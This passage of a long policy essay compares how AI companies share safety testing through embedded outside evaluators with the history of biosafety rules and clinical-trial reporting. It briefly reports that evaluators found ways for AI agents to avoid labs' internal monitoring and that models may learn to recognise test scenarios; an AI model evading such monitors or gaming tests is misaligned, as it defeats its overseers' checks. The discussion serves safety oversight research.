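The effect of the results is less clear. OpenAI pointed out that GPT-5, which it had released that August, did better on flattery, made-up facts and misuse. But most of GPT-5's training probably came before the results, so the exercise likely contributed little to those improvements. Anthropic's clearest follow-up was releasing Petri, a tool it had adapted in an early version to compare the two companies' models. The public release, about six weeks after the results came out, made the method available to others that had not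 taken part.

The companies do not seem to have published a second round. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), from that November, covers its work with nonprofits, testing firms and government institutes, but no further exchange with Anthropic. Commercial relations were poor at the time, and Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude at the start of August over alleged breaches of its terms of service, although it said it would still allow access for safety tests. Rivals can evidently keep safety testing separate from a commercial dispute, but a single exchange is not yet a regular practice.

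### The Frontier Model Forum

Companies can also share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and worrying new capabilities.

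The public can see the categories, but not what companies have shared or whether anyone acted on it. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to detect Chinese competitors who copied their models by collecting large numbers of answers, which has little to do with testing. That use fits the prediction that rivals share most readily when sharing protects their own property. The forum also publishes technical reports on subjects such as testing for biological risks, but written reports have the same limits as the laser articles that Collins studied.

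### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the break-in at Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model by its own staff. Evaluators can examine those procedures only with access to the company's internal systems.

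In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk team. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues. METR receives no payment for this work and accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees, IT之家 reports.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance. These include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. But Anthropic decides whether information fits one of the categories, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out.

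METR wrote its November assessment of research at Anthropic under looser terms that let the company redact anything non-public. When a committee of British MPs asked for the full version, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head in the UK and Ireland, refused. White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work." The narrower redaction categories might have allowed more of the evidence to be published, but the refusal shows how much a company may still want to hide from the public after showing an evaluator everything.

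OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in mid-November, with agreements that divide the work among four organizations.

| Evaluator and company | Team or length | Subject | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Redactions in set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Redactions, and a special rule for conversations with employees |
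| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run of one type, and its monitoring | Redactions and possible delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Embedded researchers | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some published |

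In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must approve the people Transluce sends. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will give its complete findings, including results the public can't see, to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has oversight of the company.

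Apollo's special rule may matter more for the spread of practices. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. People pass on tacit knowledge largely in conversation, so the rule restricts the information that outsiders find hardest to get elsewhere. Apollo can still tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

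Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. That seems fair, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. But OpenAI's arrangement has one advantage over Anthropic's agreement with METR, because four groups with different methods are less likely to miss the same thing.

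### Carrying a method from one company to another

METR has carried at least one demanding test from one AI company to a rival. METR reported that in 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Later that year, researchers from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent three weeks running much the same test at OpenAI. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that, when the testing began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn from rewards.

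OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models and has preliminarily agreed to another METR test of its monitoring. This is good evidence that an evaluator can bring a method to a company and that the company may then change its routine. But OpenAI might have extended its monitoring anyway, especially after the Hugging Face break-in, so it is uncertain how much METR contributed.

METR has also applied one procedure to several companies at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The companies didn't have to deal with one another. METR acted as a broker, but unlike Carl, who knew about a test and lacked the computing time to run it, METR had the staff and the method to do the work.

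Outside experts can improve a company's methods without running any tests. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it trained copies of them to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user could achieve. Few outside groups had the resources to repeat this, so OpenAI asked several to review its approach instead. The review took several weeks and led to changes in the final procedure. OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, so other developers of open models could learn from the review.

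Confidentiality makes it much easier to bring a method into a company than to take one out. The contract extracts that OpenAI published in 2025 exempt anything the evaluator already knew. But they treat what the evaluator learns at OpenAI, and even its own work product, as confidential information that it may use only for OpenAI. A separate clause allows noncommercial research if OpenAI approves each publication in writing. In one extract, the restrictions end after two years, except for trade secrets, but a testing method may be useless by then.

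Suppose Dina evaluates models at two companies, and at the first she learns a way to elicit a model's full abilities when it doesn't readily show them. She can't teach the method to the second company without the first's permission, but she will still remember it, and in her work there it will probably affect how long she keeps trying and where she looks. The second company benefits from her judgment while she is there, but doesn't learn the method.

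Companies have some reason for these restrictions. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and had probed its systems in May, trying unsuccessfully to reach internal data. It found no sign that they had obtained anything sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses. An evaluator with access to four rival companies is an attractive target because one successful attack could expose all of them.

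### Whether evaluators replace closeness or create it

METR, an outside evaluator, has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges (2026) quotes this acknowledgment in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants. For example, an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw.

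That criticism concerns independence, but it also matters for how practices spread. If companies give access mainly to evaluators they already know, then evaluators carry practices along existing ties, as the closeness view predicts. An embedded team also gains several of Boschma's kinds of closeness as soon as it arrives, because it shares an office with the company's staff and works under an agreement that coordinates the two organizations. After a few months, its members will probably have friends there.

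Anthropic's agreement with Accenture is a better test, because a global consulting firm is further from the small circle of AI safety researchers. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, so shared expertise still seems necessary. If Faculty's team finds problems as serious as those METR finds, that would suggest expertise and access matter more than personal ties. But Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in the industry that METR lacks.

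### Shared blind spots and unused results

The more heavily companies rely on the same tool or evaluator, the more likely they are to make the same mistake. Suppose three companies test similar models, and each test has a 20 percent chance of missing a real danger. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8 percent of the time (0.2³). If instead half of each test's 20 percent chance comes from a flaw in software they all use, there is a 10 percent chance that the flaw causes all three to miss the danger. The overall chance that all three miss it is then just over 10 percent, more than twelve times as high.

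Petri runs on Inspect, so some errors could affect both tools. Models may also learn to recognize the style of Petri's simulated situations, since anyone can read its code and examples. Every company that relied on Petri would then get falsely reassuring results at about the same time. Passing results from three companies would be weaker evidence than they appeared, closer to one result than to three independent ones.

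Using completely different tests also has a drawback. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, has pointed out that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, EconoTimes reports. The software around a model can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A sensible compromise would be to run one common test to compare models and at least one that a separate team has designed from scratch. Transluce may use some of its own tools at OpenAI, which should add a little variety.

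Better tests won't help if nobody acts on the results. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. SE Gyges is harsher, arguing that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

The changes that followed outside work in these cases were limited. OpenAI altered a training procedure and extended its monitoring. In May 2026, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise a public risk report along the lines described in METR's updated review. None of these steps required a company to give up a release. A company can make such improvements without losing much ground to competitors, so they are weak evidence of how it would respond if an evaluator recommended a long delay.

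Anthropic plans to propose by mid-December 2026 how governments could help embedded evaluators, EconoTimes reports. The proposal is meant to cover who pays the evaluators, what they can see and how they stay independent. Progress on these points would help the evaluators find out more and speak more freely. A company would still be free to ignore them unless a regulator, a large customer or its own board had decided beforehand what should happen after a bad result.

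## Whether scientists' voluntary agreements last without enforcement: the biosafety record

A company that invites evaluators in can still ignore their findings, so much depends on whether people keep promises that nobody enforces. In 1974, molecular biologists agreed to pause some of their own experiments, and they kept to the agreement even though no law required it. People who think voluntary promises hold often cite this case, but the original pause lasted only seven months, and the rules that eventually replaced it were tied to federal funding.

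### From a pause to federal guidelines

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms and to copy the result, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. Some worried that a harmless bacterium might gain genes for a toxin or antibiotic resistance, or genes from a cancer virus, and then spread.

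In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiments. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Several of the eleven signatories had developed the recombinant DNA techniques, so they were asking for a delay in their own work. The group conceded that it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk."

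The pause was meant as a stopgap, since the same letter called for an international meeting and asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and decided that most recombinant DNA research could go ahead with precautions. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* still ruled out some experiments, including those with DNA from highly dangerous organisms and those with toxin genes.

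Scientists "universally observed" the 1974 pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The Asilomar agreement held less well. Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH at the time, recalled that by the spring of 1976 the voluntary agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists," and some communities were threatening to regulate or ban the research themselves. He gives this in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* as a reason for issuing the NIH guidelines that June without waiting for an environmental review. He had a motive to stress the urgency, because he was defending a decision that had been challenged in court. Still, his account suggests that a voluntary agreement with no end date had begun to weaken in little more than a year.

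### How containment became a routine

The main principle agreed at Asilomar was that containment should match the estimated risk. Researchers couldn't work out specific precautions, such as which gloves to wear, from that principle alone. The NIH guidelines turned it into instructions by assigning each type of experiment a level on two scales, one for the laboratory and one for the bacteria.

| Level | Requirement |
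|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating airborne droplets |
| P3 | Lower air pressure inside the laboratory, so that air flows in and not out |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving |
| EK1 | A common laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which rarely settles in the human gut |
| EK2 | A weakened K-12 strain, of which about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory |
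| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose safety researchers have checked by feeding it to animals |

The biological scale could be used to estimate how many bacteria would survive an accident. A dense culture contains about a billion bacteria per milliliter. If someone spilled a milliliter of an EK2 strain, about ten bacteria would survive, while a ten-liter spill would leave about 100,000. This helps explain why the scientists at Asilomar were especially wary of cultures larger than ten liters.

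A researcher could look up an experiment, find the two levels, prepare the laboratory and submit the plan to a local biosafety committee. Under the 1976 rules, an NIH office also reviewed every permitted experiment before it began. This was useful because, as *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* points out, many of the researchers were biochemists, who had less experience with biological risks than microbiologists.

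The lookup system still needed expert judgment. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, described one application in a 1981 report on genetic engineering. The applicant had not mentioned that the species supplying the DNA could make a potent nerve toxin. NIH's advisory committee turned the proposal down only because one of its members happened to know the species.

From 1978, a fifth of each local committee's members had to come from outside the institution, and most of its records had to be public. NIH also relaxed the rules as the experiments came to look safer. By 1981, about 85 percent of permitted experiments needed only the lowest levels of containment, and about 97 percent no longer needed federal registration or review.

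It is harder to say how well people followed the rules. The Office of Technology Assessment knew of three violations, none of which had endangered anyone. It also quoted a science writer who had spent three months in a university laboratory in 1976, where young researchers thought it "almost chic not to know the NIH rules." The agency concluded that the small number of reports could mean either that the system worked or that it missed violations.

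No epidemic has come out of this research. But the experiments turned out to be less dangerous than people had feared, so the good record can't show that containment prevented one. On the four depths of adoption, biologists wrote containment into their procedures and many followed it routinely, but nobody has really shown that it worked.

### The money behind the guidelines

The guidelines were not law, but NIH enforced them by threatening to restrict or end grants. An institution that took NIH money for recombinant DNA work had to follow the guidelines in all such work, whoever paid for it. Other federal agencies adopted the same rules for the research they funded. Fredrickson also planned to ask journal editors to have authors describe their containment, which would have added a second check on compliance.

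In 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter calling for caution, and Allan Campbell proposed turning NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties. NIH's advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*).

Companies were under no such obligation, but most followed the guidelines. The Office of Technology Assessment gave several reasons. If someone sued a company after an accident, a court would probably treat the guidelines as the standard of reasonable care. Congress had considered a dozen bills to regulate the research, and companies wanted to avoid a law. Compliance was also fairly cheap for drug companies, which already took similar measures to keep their products pure. The agency worried that newer companies, which had never faced a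 serious threat of legislation, might be more tempted to skip precautions.

It found no evidence that companies were breaking the rules, but NIH made few inspections and could not punish a company that did. Patricia King, a lawyer on NIH's advisory committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds," because the committee appeared to approve projects it had no authority over. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* states that federal agencies "compelled" private laboratories to comply. Johnson and the Office of Technology Assessment, writing at the time, describe compliance as voluntary, and their accounts are more detailed.

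The companies' behavior is therefore weak evidence that voluntary agreements last without enforcement. They complied when it required little sacrifice and a law seemed possible, and few people could have noticed if they hadn't.

NIH still relies on its funding to get institutions to comply. Its *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy on all biomedical laboratory research involving biohazards. An institution that receives any NIH money would have to follow it, and the institution's biosafety committee would have to post minutes online. NIH would only encourage everyone else to follow the policy.

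### Britain's advisory group

In December 1976, Britain set up the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG), which advised on proposals one at a time. Fredrickson compared the American guidelines to an extensive legal code and the British ones to common law, with minimum rules that would develop through individual cases. The British code required stricter physical containment than the American one, gave less detail on weakened bacteria and put more emphasis on training (Cassata and de Chadarevian, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, 2025).

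GMAG drew on a wider range of people than NIH's original committee. Its first members included scientists from universities and government laboratories, as well as staff from the companies Beecham and ICI, according to Hansard (1976), the record of the British Parliament. The government planned to add representatives of laboratory employees.

British rules also reached companies more directly. From August 1978, regulations under the workplace safety law made it compulsory to notify GMAG of planned work. The code itself was not strictly enforceable, but the authorities expected employers to take account of it.

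Commercial secrecy caused trouble in Britain as well. In December 1977, GMAG began a six-month trial of a special procedure for proposals that companies considered commercially sensitive. Hansard (1978) records an MP asking on what authority the chairman had banned trade union representatives from the group. AI companies' redactions raise a similar problem, because the outsiders meant to reassure the public may not see the evidence that matters most.

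The government later abolished GMAG and had the Health and Safety Commission set up a successor in 1984, as Hansard's *Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group* records. Britain moved oversight into ordinary workplace regulation, while the United States continued to oversee research through its funding. The safety record can't show which system worked better, because the research caused no known epidemic in either country. But Britain's system shows that a legal duty to notify can coexist with case-by-case advice and cover companies that take no public money.

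### How the rules spread abroad

A small group of scientists brought the American rules to the rest of Western Europe. John Tooze and Sydney Brenner, both of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), attended the December 1975 meeting at which NIH's committee settled its draft guidelines. Tooze sent a summary to EMBO's own committee. In February 1976, four months before NIH issued the guidelines, the EMBO committee proposed using them across Western Europe outside Britain. Many of its members also sat on national committees and could press their governments to agree.

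This fits the view that practices spread between researchers who are close to each other, but the same people also spread pressure to relax the rules. Europeans had worried about competition from the start. Charles Weissmann, a Swiss member of EMBO's council, recalled that one colleague suspected the Americans of creating a "closed shop," in which they would explore their own early results while the pause kept everyone else out.

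By late 1977, a French committee had approved an experiment in a P3 laboratory that the American rules allowed only in a P4 laboratory. That December, Tooze argued at a public NIH hearing for looser rules. American and European virologists met the next month and concluded that copying viral DNA in bacteria was no more dangerous than working with the virus itself. NIH adopted most of their recommendations within the year. A high-containment laboratory that the Europeans were building in Heidelberg soon became obsolete.

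EMBO also had evidence for looser rules. In experiments it sponsored, none of the tested combinations of bacterial DNA and mouse-virus DNA was as infectious as the viral DNA alone. Because rivalry favored looser rules too, the episode can't show what would have happened if the tests had found a serious danger.

In a 1979 international survey reproduced by the Office of Technology Assessment, 28 of 39 countries had guidelines or were using another country's. Eight had drafted their own, and at least 16 had adapted the American ones. The remaining 11 countries had no guidelines or had not sent updated information, but none of them reported any laboratory doing this research, so adoption was nearly complete among the countries where guidelines were needed.

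Enforcement varied much more. Sixteen countries could enforce their guidelines through research funding, while Hungary and the Soviet Union reported that theirs had legal force. Finland's were entirely voluntary, though it planned to make them law. Only 13 countries reported national monitoring. These answers describe official rules, so they are weak evidence of how laboratories worked day to day.

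The World Health Organization (WHO) has promoted biosafety more widely through its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, first published in 1983. The manual gives laboratories a common vocabulary and set of methods, but the WHO can't force them to use it. The fourth edition, from 2020, relies less on fixed biosafety levels and more on assessing the risks of each task, partly so that laboratories with little money can choose precautions they can maintain.

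This approach requires more judgment, which staff must learn through training and experience. Professional associations can help. ABSA International (2026) represents biosafety officers, committee members and other specialists in universities, government laboratories, companies and hospitals. A biosafety officer who changes jobs can bring a working method to the new employer, as AI evaluators sometimes do.

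The 2021 Global Health Security Index found that 94 percent of the 195 countries it covers had no national oversight of research that people could misuse to cause harm. The 1979 survey mostly concerned accidents rather than misuse, so the two figures do not show a decline.

### What Asilomar left out

Historians such as Susan Wright and Sheldon Krimsky have criticized the organizers of Asilomar for reducing a broad public question to the risk of laboratory accidents. *A Controversy On Tape* describes other questions that were open at the time, including whether moving genes between species was ethical and whether the new methods would lead to the genetic engineering of people.

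The organizers' choice also suited scientists who wanted to keep control of their field. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg recalling later that researchers feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions." The committee that wrote the first NIH guidelines had only one nonscientist. It lacked expertise even on safety in the narrow sense, and Fredrickson regretted that the molecular biologists had not involved more specialists in infection.

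The Office of Technology Assessment partly defended the narrow approach. Researchers were eager to proceed, so accidents were the most immediate danger, and a wider inquiry would have taken longer. Congress could have broadened the question in 1977, but its main bills also assumed the research would continue.

The guidelines did not deal with deliberate misuse either. In 1982, NIH's advisory committee decided not to add a ban on using recombinant DNA to make biological weapons, because it thought an international treaty already covered this. The treaty had come into effect a month after Asilomar, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*. But it included no inspections, so compliance was even harder to check than with the scientists' own agreement. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty and still ran a large secret weapons program.

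AI companies' safety frameworks have a similar limitation. A company can carefully test whether its model helps novices make weapons without ever asking outsiders whether it should build a more capable model.

### Bird flu, ordered DNA and mirror life

Three later cases help separate the conditions that made the 1974 pause work.

In 2011, teams in Rotterdam and Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on such experiments, which they later extended to about a year. They ended it in January 2013 for countries that had settled on rules. Researchers with US funding waited for new funding rules, which came the next month. In 2014, the US government stopped funding some experiments that could make influenza and certain coronaviruses more dangerous, and did not resume until 2017.

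As in 1974, a small group agreed to a short delay, and a funder then took over. The year-long pause gave governments time to write rules, but scientists still disagreed about whether the experiments were worth the risk.

Companies that make DNA to order have kept up a voluntary practice for much longer. Several formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to check their customers and the sequences ordered. Experts interviewed for *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* noted that the arrangement was largely voluntary and covered only about 80 percent of orders. One biotechnology expert complained that "we can't get anyone else to govern us."

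If one supplier refuses a customer, the customer can try another, so screening 80 percent of orders does not stop 80 percent of misuse. Screening can also fail. In 2023, researchers at MIT placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them.

A 2024 federal framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. At the start of 2026, screening in the United States was still largely voluntary. The European Commission had proposed a law that would make it compulsory in the EU.

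Mirror life is the easiest of the three to give up. Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms, so immune systems might fail to recognize it and natural predators might be unable to digest it. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create such a bacterium without strong evidence that it would be safe. Some of them had worked toward creating mirror cells.

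When scientists warned against building mirror cells, no laboratory could make one, and they thought it would take at least a decade. They left researchers free to work on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. Researchers have therefore given up very little so far. The warning will be harder to follow if someone comes close to building a mirror cell, or if a company finds a profitable use for one.

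### The same conditions at AI companies

| Case | Who had to agree | Who could enforce rules | Cost of restraint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A small research field | Mainly NIH and other funders | Some months of research | The pause held until Asilomar, and funders' rules followed |
| H5N1, 2012 | A few dozen researchers | Funders | About a year of research | The pause held, and funders' rules followed |
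| DNA screening, since 2009 | Many competing suppliers | No single body | Staff time and lost orders | The practice lasted, with large gaps |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | A few specialized groups | Several funders | Very little so far | Too early to tell |
| Pausing AI development | A few leaders and their closest rivals | Governments, with limited powers | Revenue, customers and a technical lead | Several companies weakened their pledges |

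A small community is the easiest condition to satisfy, because the leading AI companies are few enough for their chief executives to hold a meeting. But an agreement would also have to include the developers close behind them, some of which are in China. AI companies' employees move between companies and know one another, as molecular biologists did in the 1970s, but they can't commit their employers to a pause.

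AI companies have no equivalent of NIH, because no single funder could cut off a company for ignoring a safety rule. Governments come closest, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed. Suppliers of advanced chips and computing power could also attach conditions to sales, but several of them compete with or invest in those companies.

AI companies differ most from the biologists in what they could lose by pausing. Biologists who paused risked losing a discovery to a rival, which matters a great deal to a scientist, but their laboratories didn't depend on selling the result. An AI company that pauses may lose customers and the money to build its next system, as in the racing model. DNA suppliers are a better guide to AI companies than the scientists at Asilomar because they also compete for customers. Their experience suggests that AI companies could keep up a cheap form of screening for years while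 leaving gaps that a determined person could exploit.

The threat of a law helped persuade biotechnology companies to follow voluntary biosafety guidelines, and a similar threat could work on AI companies. California and the EU have already passed AI safety laws.

NIH and Anthropic also relaxed their rules for different reasons. NIH lowered containment levels largely because experts and experiments increasingly suggested that the danger was small, even if European competition added pressure. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause while its evidence about the danger was still ambiguous, partly because of its competitors.

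AI companies could copy the local biosafety committee without waiting for one another. NIH's draft policy would require at least two members from outside the institution, bar members from approving their own projects, and have the committee publish its minutes. An AI company could have a similar committee review each major training run and release. The company would have to redact some of the minutes, and GMAG's experience suggests it would be tempted to exclude the outsiders from the most sensitive discussions.

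## Whether adoption on paper changes what is done

An AI company could set up a safety committee with outside members, publish its minutes and still release every model on the date it had planned. All four views of how practices spread rely on counts of adopters, such as twelve companies with safety frameworks or 22,714 registered trials. Most of these are counts of documents, which are easy to find. How useful the counts are depends on how often the people who sign a document do what it describes.

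### Why organizations separate words from work

Sociologists use the term decoupling for a gap between what an organization announces and what it does. John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who made the idea famous in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), argued that organizations often adopt formal rules and departments because outsiders consider them proper, and that doing so brings money, staff and goodwill. Following the rules closely can get in the way of the work, so managers keep the rules officially in place but let employees do their jobs as they think best. Managers also discourage close inspection and define success in terms that are easy to meet. A hospital, for example, promises to treat patients rather than to cure them. An AI company can likewise promise to test its models without promising to find their flaws.

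A safety team may write a policy in good faith but never get the staff needed to carry it out, so the policy is adopted on paper and practice doesn't change.

Outside pressure and weak inspection together produce decoupling, in which a company adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out. For example, suppose that writing a safety policy costs a company 1 unit and carrying it out costs another 10. A company with no policy loses some goodwill, because anyone can see that it has none. A company that ignores its policy loses 20 units, but only if someone catches it.

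| Goodwill lost without a policy | Chance of getting caught | Cost of no policy | Cost of ignoring a policy | Cost of following it | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 | 3 | 11 | No policy |
| 5 | 10% | 5 | 3 | 11 | Write it and ignore it |
| 15 | 10% | 15 | 3 | 11 | Write it and ignore it |
| 5 | 60% | 5 | 13 | 11 | No policy |
| 15 | 60% | 15 | 13 | 11 | Write it and follow it |

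In this example, pressure alone leads the company to adopt a policy it doesn't follow, and tripling the pressure has no further effect. Better inspection alone leads the company to withdraw its policy or, more realistically, rewrite it in vaguer terms. The company changes its conduct only when it faces both pressure and better inspection.

### Registered trials with missing results

Medical journals got researchers to register their trials. A 2007 American law also required the organizations in charge of many drug and device trials to post results in the same registry, usually within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked all 4,209 trials whose results had come due under the law's current rules. The organizations had posted results for 64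 percent of the trials, and had done so on time for 41 percent.

Companies had better compliance than universities, and organizations with many trials had much better compliance than those with few, so some of the failure may have come from a lack of staff who knew the procedure. But compliance had not improved since the middle of 2018. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had the power to fine offenders but had fined nobody. *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* dates that power to a 2016 rule.

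The record was far worse where the law didn't apply, and it doesn't apply to most of the 500,000 or more studies in the registry (*The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* gives the count for July 2024). *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that in October 2020, thirty leading British universities had 1,468 trials with no results in the American registry more than 395 days after completion, about nine in ten of the trials due. Only four of the overdue trials clearly came under the American law. For the rest, the universities had ethical standards to follow, including the Declaration of Helsinki, an international code for medical research that has called since 2013 for results to be reported, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*.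 Some of the missing results may have appeared in journals or other registries.

Trials behind new drug approvals are at the other extreme. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compares 101 trials that the 2007 law didn't cover with 41 that it did, all of psychiatric and neurological drugs. Drugmakers registered 64 percent of the trials the law didn't cover and posted results for 10 percent. They registered all 41 of the covered trials and posted results for every one, in 32 cases within 30 days of the drug's approval.

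Drugmakers may also have stopped hiding some unfavorable results. Of the 29 earlier trials that failed to show a clear benefit, 17 either went unpublished or appeared with a misleading interpretation, compared with one of six later ones. Six trials are too few to be sure, but chance can't explain a rise from 10 to 100 percent in posted results. A drugmaker seeking approval has to show the FDA its trials, so the agency knows which ones exist, and the company badly needs a favorable decision. The sample includes only approved drugs, and the makers of abandoned drugs have less reason to please the agency.

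A posted result can still be unreliable. In *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020) found at least one discrepancy between the registry and the paper in 74 percent of the large late-stage trials they examined from leading journals, though many of the discrepancies could be trivial. Some researchers have also avoided the deadline for posting results by leaving a finished trial marked "ongoing," according to work cited in *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials*. Counts of overdue trials don't include these trials.

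### Plans and promises of data

No regulator enforces preregistration, so it depends on readers who compare the paper with the plan. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) made this comparison for all 27 studies that earned a preregistration badge in *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017, and sent their findings to the papers' authors for comment. Two studies had followed their plans exactly. Of the rest, one disclosed every change, fifteen disclosed some, and nine disclosed none.

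Changing the plan can improve a study, for instance when the plan rests on a mistake. But an undisclosed change is a problem because the plan exists to limit chance findings. If a researcher can choose among five independent analyses, each with a 5 percent chance of finding an effect that isn't there, at least one will do so about 23 percent of the time (1 − 0.95^5), while a reader who trusts the badge will assume 5 percent.

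*A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals*, a later check using the same method, reports that four papers, 28 percent of the sample, had kept to their plans or disclosed every change. That is better than 3 in 27, but with samples this small the difference could easily be due to chance.

Researchers have a reason not to report departures from a preregistered plan. In *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, 45 percent of those who had never preregistered worried that departing from a plan would make their study less credible, and 17 percent of those who had preregistered said they had run into this problem. Authors can avoid this loss of credibility by not mentioning the departure, as long as few readers open the plan.

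Promises to share data on request are kept even less often. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022), in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, requested the data for 1,792 papers that carried such a promise. BioMed Central had published all of the papers in January 2019, so the data were recent. Only 254 authors replied, and 123 (7 percent of the 1,792) supplied the data. Most papers in the *BMJ Open* badge trial carried the same kind of promise.

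The data rule at *Cognition* did better. Hardwicke and colleagues tried to recompute the main results of 35 articles with reusable data. They succeeded with 11 on their own and with 11 more after the authors helped. In the other 13, at least one number still didn't match, though the errors did not seem to overturn any conclusions.

Under the rule, 78 percent of articles said their data were available, and 49 percent had data that others could reuse. If those 35 articles are typical, only about 15 percent had results that an outsider could reproduce alone. Counting data statements therefore overstates the practice about fivefold, if the aim is to let strangers check the work. But reusable data had been rare before the rule, so the rule still changed a great deal even though authors followed it imperfectly.

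### What twelve frameworks commit companies to

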